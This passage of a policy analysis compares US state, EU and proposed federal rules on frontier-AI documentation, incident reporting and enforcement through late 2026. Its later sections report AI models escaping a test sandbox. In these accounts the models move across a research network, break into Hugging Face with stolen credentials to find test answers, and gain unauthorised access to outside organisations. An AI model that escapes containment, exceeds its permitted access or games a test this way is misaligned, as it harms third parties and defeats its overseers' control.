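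A first report in the states can be very short. It gives the date, a plain description of the event and the reasons it qualifies. The reporting forms in California and New York must also include a question about whether the company was using the model internally. The European Commission expects much more from signatories, who must identify the victims, trace the chain of events, describe their response and provide a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. The Commission issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

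Until an incident is resolved, the company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days after the resolution. The states allow amended reports but do not require them.

Reporting an incident under the Code is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal doubts, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, whether that principle will hold in practice. The American laws contain no such assurance, but they exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The public will instead get anonymised annual summaries, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

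South Korea requires A to monitor and respond to safety incidents and send the results to the ministry. China's Interim Measures require a provider that finds illegal content to stop it and report it promptly, but set no fixed number of days.

### A theft that injures nobody

Suppose that in April 2027 an intruder copies the weights of A's new model, and nobody is hurt.

In the EU, A has five days to report the theft and may also have to revise its Model Report. If A had argued that the model was safe because its chatbot refuses dangerous requests, that argument would no longer hold, because a thief with the weights can run the model without A's filters and train it to stop refusing.

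A company that had not signed the Code would have more room to argue that a cybersecurity breach was not a serious incident. The AI Act's own definition covers death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not mention cybersecurity breaches, which the Code added.

In California, New York and Illinois, A does not have to report the theft, because all three laws count stolen weights as an incident only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". The 24-hour rule does not clearly require a report either, because it applies only to events that already count as incidents. If the thief later uses the model to injure someone, A will have to report, but by then it may have known about the theft for months. This is a serious gap in laws meant to give early warning, because officials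 can do most about a stolen model before anyone uses it.

California or New York could still sue A if it had promised in its framework to protect the weights in a certain way and had not done so. Illinois could do the same from 2028, when its framework duty begins. California's whistleblower section defines an incident more broadly, including thefts that cause only loss of property, but that definition helps determine which employees the law protects and does not require A to report anything.

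In South Korea, A's duty to report depends on whether the ministry counts a theft that caused no harm as a safety incident. If A ran a service in China, the country's general cybersecurity law would probably require a report, but the generative AI rules set no deadline for reporting stolen weights.

### Nine frameworks in the CSIS study

CSIS compared six state bills, the Safety and Security Chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. The state bills were SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. CSIS found four measures in all nine texts: developers write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them.

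The texts differed on which models, risks and harms to cover, and on which companies to regulate. SB 1047 would have regulated cloud providers and auditors as well as developers, while SB 53 regulates only developers. Support for outside evaluation rose and fell as bills moved through the legislatures. The later state bills did not include SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

Agreement among the nine texts is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's wording and the study includes no Asian law. CSIS itself attributes much of the agreement to the same companies, researchers and campaigners working on several texts. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a drafting group for the EU Code. CSIS also calls the shared measures a minimum common denominator, the outcome Howell and Ifayemi had warned against in 2024.

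The study's broad conclusion is sound, but the legal texts contradict it on several details.

- CSIS gives Illinois an ordinary reporting deadline of 15 days. The Illinois General Assembly set it at 72 hours.
- It limits SB 53 to developers with at least $500 million in revenue and dates its start to January 2027. The law has applied since January 2026, and the California Legislature requires smaller frontier developers to publish basic transparency reports and report incidents too.
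- It describes a general duty to keep compliance documents for a model's lifetime plus five years. California and the New York State Legislature require developers to keep the unredacted text of published documents for five years. Illinois has the longer period, but only for audit reports.
- It treats publication of the framework as common to every text. The EU Code requires only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

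In *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, Fine reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the two laws have little in common beyond being governance frameworks. The comparisons differ mainly in scope. Fine includes the AI Act's rules for high-risk products, which have no counterpart in SB 53, while CSIS focuses on the most advanced models. CSIS's comparison is more useful for a company like A.

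### Same, extra work or contradiction

Most of the differences between these laws fall in the middle of Howell and Ifayemi's spectrum of interoperability.

| Difference | Place on the spectrum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports and internal-use summaries in the three states | Same | The required contents match, and Illinois's format is acceptable everywhere |
| Safety frameworks in the three states | Same | A framework detailed enough for New York also meets the other two laws |
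| State and EU safety frameworks | Extra work | The EU wants more risks, measurable tiers and forecasts |
| Training-data summaries | Extra work | The headings differ, but one page can hold both |
| Thresholds | Extra work | A developer must classify each model separately under each law |
| Definitions of severe risk | Extra work | One assessment can cover both the European list and the American casualty figures |
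| Public and confidential versions | Extra work | The states accept redacted copies, while the AI Office wants full ones |
| Incident reports | Extra work | Events, contents and deadlines all differ |
| Disclosure statements, the Illinois audit and South Korean submissions | Extra work | Each goes to a different authority under its own procedure |
| Chinese filings | Extra work | The tests and pass marks are specific to China |

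These AI laws do not contradict each other, because none forbids a document that another requires. A company can also meet all of their incident-reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest one.

Secrecy laws could still create a contradiction. The European Commission accepts redactions in a Model Report if national security law requires them, but for incident reports the Code mentions only redactions needed to comply with other EU law. If a foreign government stole A's weights and the US government classified the details, A might have to break American law to give the AI Office the full account it had promised.

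Chinese developers could face a similar problem. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If Chinese officials treated the AI Office as such a body and refused approval, a developer with a powerful model on the EU market could not legally hand over records that the AI Act requires it to provide.

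## What developers have disclosed and how regulators have responded

The largest developers have published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but they still disclose little about their training data, computing power and how people use their models. Regulators have had less time to act, because California's law on severe risks took effect in January 2026 and the European Commission could not fine a model provider until August 2026.

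### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have scored developers on public disclosure since October 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scores each company on 100 indicators, worth one point each. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. A company earns a point, for example, by publishing the energy used in the final training run, or its five largest sources of licensed data.

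The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, the researchers collected public information. They used AI agents to help with the search but checked each item by hand. They also gave companies a chance to clarify their practices and disclose more.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Main source of information |
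|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public material that the researchers collected |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, public material on six |

The averages are hard to compare because the method kept changing. Much of the rise in 2024 came from asking companies for reports, which gave new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers rewrote many indicators to require more specific facts and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

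Some of the decline, however, came from developers disclosing less. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score fell 37 points between the two editions, Meta's 29 and OpenAI's 14, and changes to the indicators may not explain drops that large.

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that these five companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect how much staff time each company was willing to spend on reporting.

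Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, how their models were used and how that use affected the economy. Developers that released their models' weights were not necessarily open about anything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged only 30. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had been trained on the answer.

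### Signatories of the EU Code

Companies that had signed the EU Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that had not. Most of the difference came from indicators on distribution and use, such as usage policies.

The Code is unlikely to have caused much of it. The final text came out in July 2025, and the researchers had finished scoring before October. Companies that already kept good records also had less to lose by signing. Even full compliance might add few points, because most of the Code's documents go to the AI Office or downstream providers, while the Index scores public disclosure.

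The sample is also small. IBM, a signatory, scored 95, and in a group of seven companies, replacing a score of 36 with a 95 raises the average by more than eight points. Mistral signed the whole Code and still finished in the bottom group, which averaged 15. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI all signed, and each scored lower in 2025 than in 2024. A fair test would score the same companies on the same indicators for several years.

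### Documents that are hard to find and compare

Even when a developer publishes the right facts, readers may struggle to find them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 headings, and evaluation information under 52.

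Over 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

The researchers then built an automated system to score 50 models. It searches the web for each item on a list, and three language models vote on whether the developer has covered the item in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. Safety evaluation and critical risks make up 45% of the score. The models together lost the most points for gaps in what developers disclosed about deception tests, 148 of a possible 200. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations and 116 of 200 on child safety.

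Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI a score of about 80%, one of the highest, but xAI came joint last in the Foundation Model Transparency Index with 14 out of 100. Both scores could be accurate, because Mamirov and colleagues give most weight to risks and safety tests, which xAI's model cards cover at length, while the Index has many questions about data, labour, compute and use. A buyer who saw only one score would get a misleading picture of how open xAI is.

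The Index is the more reliable of the two, because people checked its evidence. Mamirov and colleagues also took their legal baseline from Annex IV of the AI Act, which lists the documentation required for high-risk AI systems. The lists for general-purpose models are in Annexes XI and XII, so a score of 80% does not mean a developer meets 80% of its duties under the Act. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about its method, describing 23 scored subsections in the text but listing 36 in the table.

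### What a disclosure score can show about safety

A disclosure score measures how much outsiders can find out about a company, which matters for safety because they can't check a test the company has kept secret. Scores can also show that a company has stopped publishing something, or that the whole industry neglects a risk. The points lost on deception are an example, but they don't show whether a developer never tested for deception or tested and didn't disclose it.

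A high score shows that a developer disclosed a lot, not that its models are safe. A developer could publish alarming risk evaluation results, release the model anyway, and still earn every point for risk evaluation. IBM's score of 95 does not show that its models are less dangerous than Anthropic's, and a small, harmless model with no documentation would score close to zero.

Extensive documentation does not prevent accidents either. Mamirov and colleagues judged that, of the five leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5 had documentation with the most extensive sections on safety evaluation. In July 2026, later OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts the model cards.

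### The AI Act on Hugging Face

Most studies of disclosure concentrate on large companies. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues studied other developers by searching Hugging Face in September 2026 for any mention of the AI Act. They covered all public models, datasets and demonstration apps created up to 2 September, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine. Their data included more than 4.2 million cards, a million discussions and 73 million commits (records of changes to files).

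Two researchers independently categorized the 3,332 records that matched the search terms. They agreed on 96% and settled the rest together. More than half the records were irrelevant, many because "AIA" is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands. The final set had 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 commits. Roughly one card in 3,000 mentioned the Act.

Of those 1,394 cards, 1,129 contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a short paragraph. Some owners declared that their model complied, and others passed the responsibility to users. Few explained how they had complied. In nine cards, the owners argued that the Act did not apply. One of these owners treated the threshold of 10^23 operations as part of the Act, although it appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

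Fifteen discussions alleged that someone had broken the Act, but one user started ten of them, and other people reported that user for spam in three cases. In another discussion, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators, explained that they had retired the models partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements". The law had contributed to the models' withdrawal rather than to better documentation.

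These low numbers do not prove that developers are ignoring the law, because an owner can publish everything the Act requires without mentioning the Act, and many of the three million models on the platform are probably too small or specialised to count as general-purpose. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some owners are relying on the open-source exemption without meeting its conditions. They want Hugging Face to check automatically whether a model needs documentation and to offer a template.

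### Safety frameworks in 2026

The clearest change is in safety frameworks. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its plan described how it evaluates the risks of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, and how it would respond to an incident. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that matches its practices to both SB 53 and the EU Code, according to Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI Publishes Governance Framework as AI Regulation Bites*.

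The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions.

Companies had reasons besides the laws to produce these documents. Before either law applied, the Oxford study by Stelling and colleagues found relevant passages in several companies' documents for most of the safety measures in a draft of the EU Code. The study looked at a single point in time, so it cannot show how much the laws added.

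Some promises became weaker while the documents grew longer. The same Future of Life Institute index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 and competition both give companies a reason to promise less, and the timing alone is not enough to separate their effects.

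### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

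The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with a high cybersecurity rating. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

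OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this kind of independence. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project argued that this evidence was inconclusive, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing long tasks alone. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found the framework unambiguous.

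OpenAI's reading may be right, but the company wrote the ambiguous sentence and explained it only when it released the model. If developers can routinely wait until release to explain ambiguous commitments, their frameworks will bind them much less than legislators seem to have intended with SB 53. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by amending its framework first. As Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out, SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

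Only the attorney general, Rob Bonta, can take such a case to court. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. In the same month, Bonta said he was adding in-house expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

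### The Hugging Face hack and the American response

The escape in July 2026 tested the rules on incidents. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models ran in an isolated environment with one outside connection, a service that fetches software packages. KQED describes the sequence from OpenAI's account:

1. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out.
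2. They moved between machines on OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access.
3. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test.
4. They broke into its systems, using stolen credentials among other methods.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California. SB 53's reporting duty mostly depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the hack caused none. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and this was a test of hacking. Even without the exclusion, the state would have had to show that the models used deception against OpenAI in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

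State officials instead turned to older laws. A coalition of 15 states sent OpenAI a letter demanding transparency and telling it to stop the kind of testing that had led to the Hugging Face breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama then issued a subpoena and is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection laws, Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would give a technical report to the relevant authorities and publish its findings.

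Bonta also opened an investigation. He said he was watching whether the AI industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to a Politico story relayed by Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). That list does not include SB 53, but he may still use it, for instance if OpenAI's framework promised security measures that the company had not taken. His separate agreement with OpenAI, from its 2025 restructuring, requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

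OpenAI publicly supported SB 53 in August as part of an effort to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry", according to Fortune (2026). One expert told the magazine that this might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

### The EU's enforcement powers

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the four main ones by article.

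| Article of the AI Act | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, and demand access to it where necessary |
| 93 | Order a provider to correct a problem, and if necessary restrict or withdraw the model |
| 101 | Impose fines |

The maximum EU fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For a large developer, regulators' power to take a model off the European market may be an even greater threat.

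The AI Office also opened three channels for outside information. Anyone can complain about a suspected violation within its remit, downstream providers can report a developer that has given them inadequate documents, and people who work with AI companies can report problems confidentially. These channels could matter a great deal because the office is small. Agence Europe reported that it had 140 staff in the spring of 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. The people who drafted the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100.

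In March, an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had readily shared information but that larger ones were hesitant, including about the mandatory training-data summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a partner at Prighter, a firm that represents model providers in the EU. That date fits an interview Euractiv published on 26 August, *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers that week.

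Reports differ on who received the requests, mainly because there were two sets of questions. A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). According to Euractiv, these companies had to explain how they follow EU copyright rules. The Commission had picked developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

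Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety and security. Virkkunen would not name them, and said the Commission had left out providers with which it was already in close contact. The questions covered:

- cybersecurity and physical protection, including how the company would stop a person or an AI from stealing the model;
- the access that outside evaluators get;
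- what the company does with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

These questions closely follow the Code's Safety and Security Chapter, so a signatory with a thorough Model Report should already have most of the answers. A company that ignores such a request can expect a second one, after which the Commission can fine it.

In October Virkkunen spoke at a summit in Dublin about requests on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". These subjects match the August questions, so the requests may well be the same ones. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. In Anthropic's case, a model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU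 AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, the two companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, since most of its duties apply to models on the EU market. The Commission has a reasonable case against OpenAI. One of the two models that Hugging Face identified was already public, according to a California State Assembly committee paper. The duty to notify the Commission about a powerful model can also begin during development, before release. The case is weaker for a model that a company hasn't released and may never release.

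OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, as Euractiv reported, though SB 53 probably did not require it to notify California. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, still complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

No fine or formal finding appears to have followed by early December 2026. Officials must keep the companies' answers confidential, so the public may learn little about them unless the Commission fines a provider or restricts a model.

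## The dispute over a patchwork and the attempts at one rule, 2025 to 2026

Howell and Ifayemi's 2024 warning of a patchwork has become a political argument in the United States. According to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, President Trump claimed in a December 2025 executive order that excessive state regulation would produce 50 different regimes, hold back innovation and make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. Whether that justifies overriding the states depends on how much harm the differences between their laws do and which differences a federal rule would remove.

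### How different rules could do harm

The most obvious harm is duplicated work. Patrick McLaughlin, an economist interviewed for the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), calls this "the 50-state tollbooth problem" and compares it to shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany, where ships had to pay at every tollbooth. The comparison fits separate fees, filings and audits well, because the company pays again each time. It fits safety frameworks less well, because a developer can give California and New York the same one. Five of the 11 documents that the three states would require from developer A, the large company in the earlier example, can be copies.

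So far, documents are hard to compare mostly because of variation within each set of rules, though differences between the rules can also make comparison impossible. The three state frontier laws require the same facts in a transparency report but let each developer present them in its own way. The 947 different section names that Mamirov and colleagues found in model documentation reflect developers' own habits, since few developers were following a legal template. A single national law with no standard format would leave documents about as hard to compare.

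The argument about small firms is weak for the frontier laws, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It is stronger for other rules. Developer B, with revenue of $100 million, must prepare seven documents for the EU and one under California's training-data law, AB 2013. For start-ups, AB 2013 and the EU's lower thresholds are therefore a greater concern than SB 53.

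Companies may also delay a release or skip a market when they cannot tell what its rules require. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama model in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. The dispute was mainly over the use of personal data for training, so the case is weak evidence about documentation rules. Neither the EU nor the American states make developers wait for officials to approve their documents before release. China requires filings before launch, a requirement that American law cannot change.

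A developer might also move to wherever the rules are laxest. Moving its head office would achieve little, since the EU's rules cover any company that supplies a model there and New York's law covers models deployed or operated in the state. The risk is greater for models a company uses only internally, which it could perhaps train and run in a state with no frontier law.

### What compliance costs

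People who warn about a patchwork seldom estimate what the frontier laws would cost. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, tried to do so in *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* (2025). He asked several language models to estimate how many hours a company would need to comply with particular bills. For New York's RAISE Act, the estimates ranged from roughly 1,000 to 3,000 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, 3,000 hours would cost $600,000, or 0.12% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold to count as large.

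This is weak evidence, since the models' estimates were guesses that could not be checked against any company's accounts. Rinehart also used an earlier version of the RAISE Act, and his figure leaves out the Illinois audit, which may be the most expensive duty in the three laws. But the true cost would have to be ten times his estimate to exceed 1% of such a company's revenue.

Much larger figures come from privacy law. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022), by Castro, Dascoli and Diebold of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, estimated that if all 50 states had their own privacy law, the laws would together cost out-of-state businesses between $98 billion and $112 billion a year. Privacy laws can reach any business that keeps customer records, from airlines to dentists, so that total is not a sound estimate for rules that cover a handful of AI developers.

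### Three frontier laws and more than a thousand bills

Opponents of state regulation often cite the number of AI bills. R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* counts more than 1,500 with some connection to AI. Counting more narrowly, the Future of Privacy Forum found 210 bills in 42 states in 2025 that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, according to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*. Many bills also fail. Built In reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures counted just over 100 AI laws adopted across 38 states in the first half of 2025.

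Most of these have nothing to do with documenting a frontier model. State legislators were most active on companion chatbots in 2026, introducing more than 100 bills and passing laws in 14 states, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). A company that runs a companion chatbot may well face a patchwork of state laws, but the developer of the underlying model has three state frontier laws to follow, two of which copy most of their wording from the third.

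The number of laws doesn't show whether they conflict, either. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* examined state AI laws enacted between 2023 and 2025 and concluded that they showed a growing consensus about how Americans want AI to be governed, and that this consensus could serve as a template for a federal law. The argument is about AI laws in general, but it fits the frontier laws particularly well.

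### The case for letting states go first

CSIS argues that states are useful test beds because their strictest proposals failed and their more modest ones became law. The federal bills now before Congress support this view. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, takes its definition of catastrophic risk largely from California, its disclosure statement from New York and its compliance audit from Illinois. Congress would have had far fewer state provisions to borrow if it had banned state laws in 2025.

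Adam Thierer of R Street argued in testimony to the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that the idea of states as laboratories fails when one or two big states effectively set the terms for everyone, because national firms must then follow the most aggressive rules. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, warned a House subcommittee that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development.

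Thierer is right about how the process works. A company that wants one framework for all three states has to write it to New York's standard, so Texans will read the same document even though they had no vote on that standard. This has done little harm so far because large developers can easily meet New York's standard, but it could do more if one state's requirements became much stricter.

The three frontier laws may soon diverge. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, an emergency power to shut AI down and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes the plan as an effort to keep up with the technology. If California adopted it, the three laws would no longer be close copies. SB 53 itself could also diverge from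 the other two in how officials apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

Some people who don't want heavy regulation also support the existing laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, compares the three states' laws and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good argument for requiring disclosure first, but it supports a federal disclosure law as much as state ones.

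### The failed moratorium and the president's order

Federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, is the most direct way to end differences between states. In the first serious attempt, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which would have displaced state laws without replacing them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That autumn, House Republicans considered adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill but dropped the idea.

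Some of the opposition came from Republicans. Senator Marsha Blackburn said the moratorium could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*. She wanted Congress to pass its own protections for children and privacy before it blocked state laws. Meanwhile, the states continued to consider frontier bills, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found had converged on transparency and dropped some of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, such as developer liability.

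Trump then tried to pressure the states without Congress. His December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois passed a stricter law in 2026.

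In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national law, which Congress still had to write. Hayden, in *New IFS Report on State AI Laws*, notes that the administration wanted a "minimally burdensome" federal standard that would preempt state rules. CSIS describes the recommendations as a lean document with seven pillars.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. Unlike the moratorium, it would have replaced state documentation rules with federal ones. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, large developers would publish safety frameworks, and every frontier developer would publish transparency reports and report serious incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),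 the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

In return, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected this to displace AB 2013 and part of a California law on watermarking. The office said the three frontier laws would be "federalized", though the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the draft could preempt all three.

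The draft drew criticism from both sides. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it took the floor set by state laws and "turns it into a federal ceiling". States could not have added requirements of their own, as they normally can with a federal minimum. Some in industry objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

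### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill that grew out of the June draft. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations but creates three tiers of developer instead of two.

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
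| Very large developer | Not part of the summary the sponsors gave | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Large developers, to federal minimum standards |
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer, in machine-readable form |
| Incident reports | To CAISI | To a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, normally within 72 hours |
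| Outside checks | Federally licensed verifiers for large developers | Yearly audit for large developers; licensed verifiers as well for very large ones |
| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating the development" of models | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| End of preemption | After three years | No end date |
| Status | Discussion draft | In two House committees |

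Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a quarterly summary of risks from internal use and file an annual disclosure statement. They would have to give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they published with redactions. The maximum penalty for most violations would be $1 million, and each day would count as a new violation. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue under the federal law.

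The FRONTIER Act would require licensed verifiers to judge whether a company's framework is adequate, which no state requires. Under the bill, a framework is adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a judgment that will be extremely hard to make consistently. An Illinois auditor will check whether a company followed its own framework, so a company could pass that audit and still fail the federal review. The verifier would report at least every six months, recommend corrections and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model, and a company that defied the order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

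The bill would also require developers to report stolen model weights within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt, whereas the three states require a report only after death or injury. Loss of control would also count as an incident without an injury, so OpenAI might have had to report its models' escape in July 2026.

Other parts of the bill are weaker than state law. It does not protect whistleblowers. It penalises false information only in particular documents, such as transparency reports and disclosure statements, whereas California bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. For transparency reports, the penalty applies only if the developer knew the statement was inaccurate. The Under Secretary could raise but not lower the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, even if smaller models became dangerous.

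On balance, the text suggests that a single rule need not be weak. The greater danger is that Congress will weaken it before passing it. CSIS found that outside evaluation was repeatedly dropped from state bills when industry objected, and the verifiers are an obvious target. If Congress removed them but kept the preemption clause, Carson's description of a federal ceiling would be accurate.

### Which state rules the bill would displace

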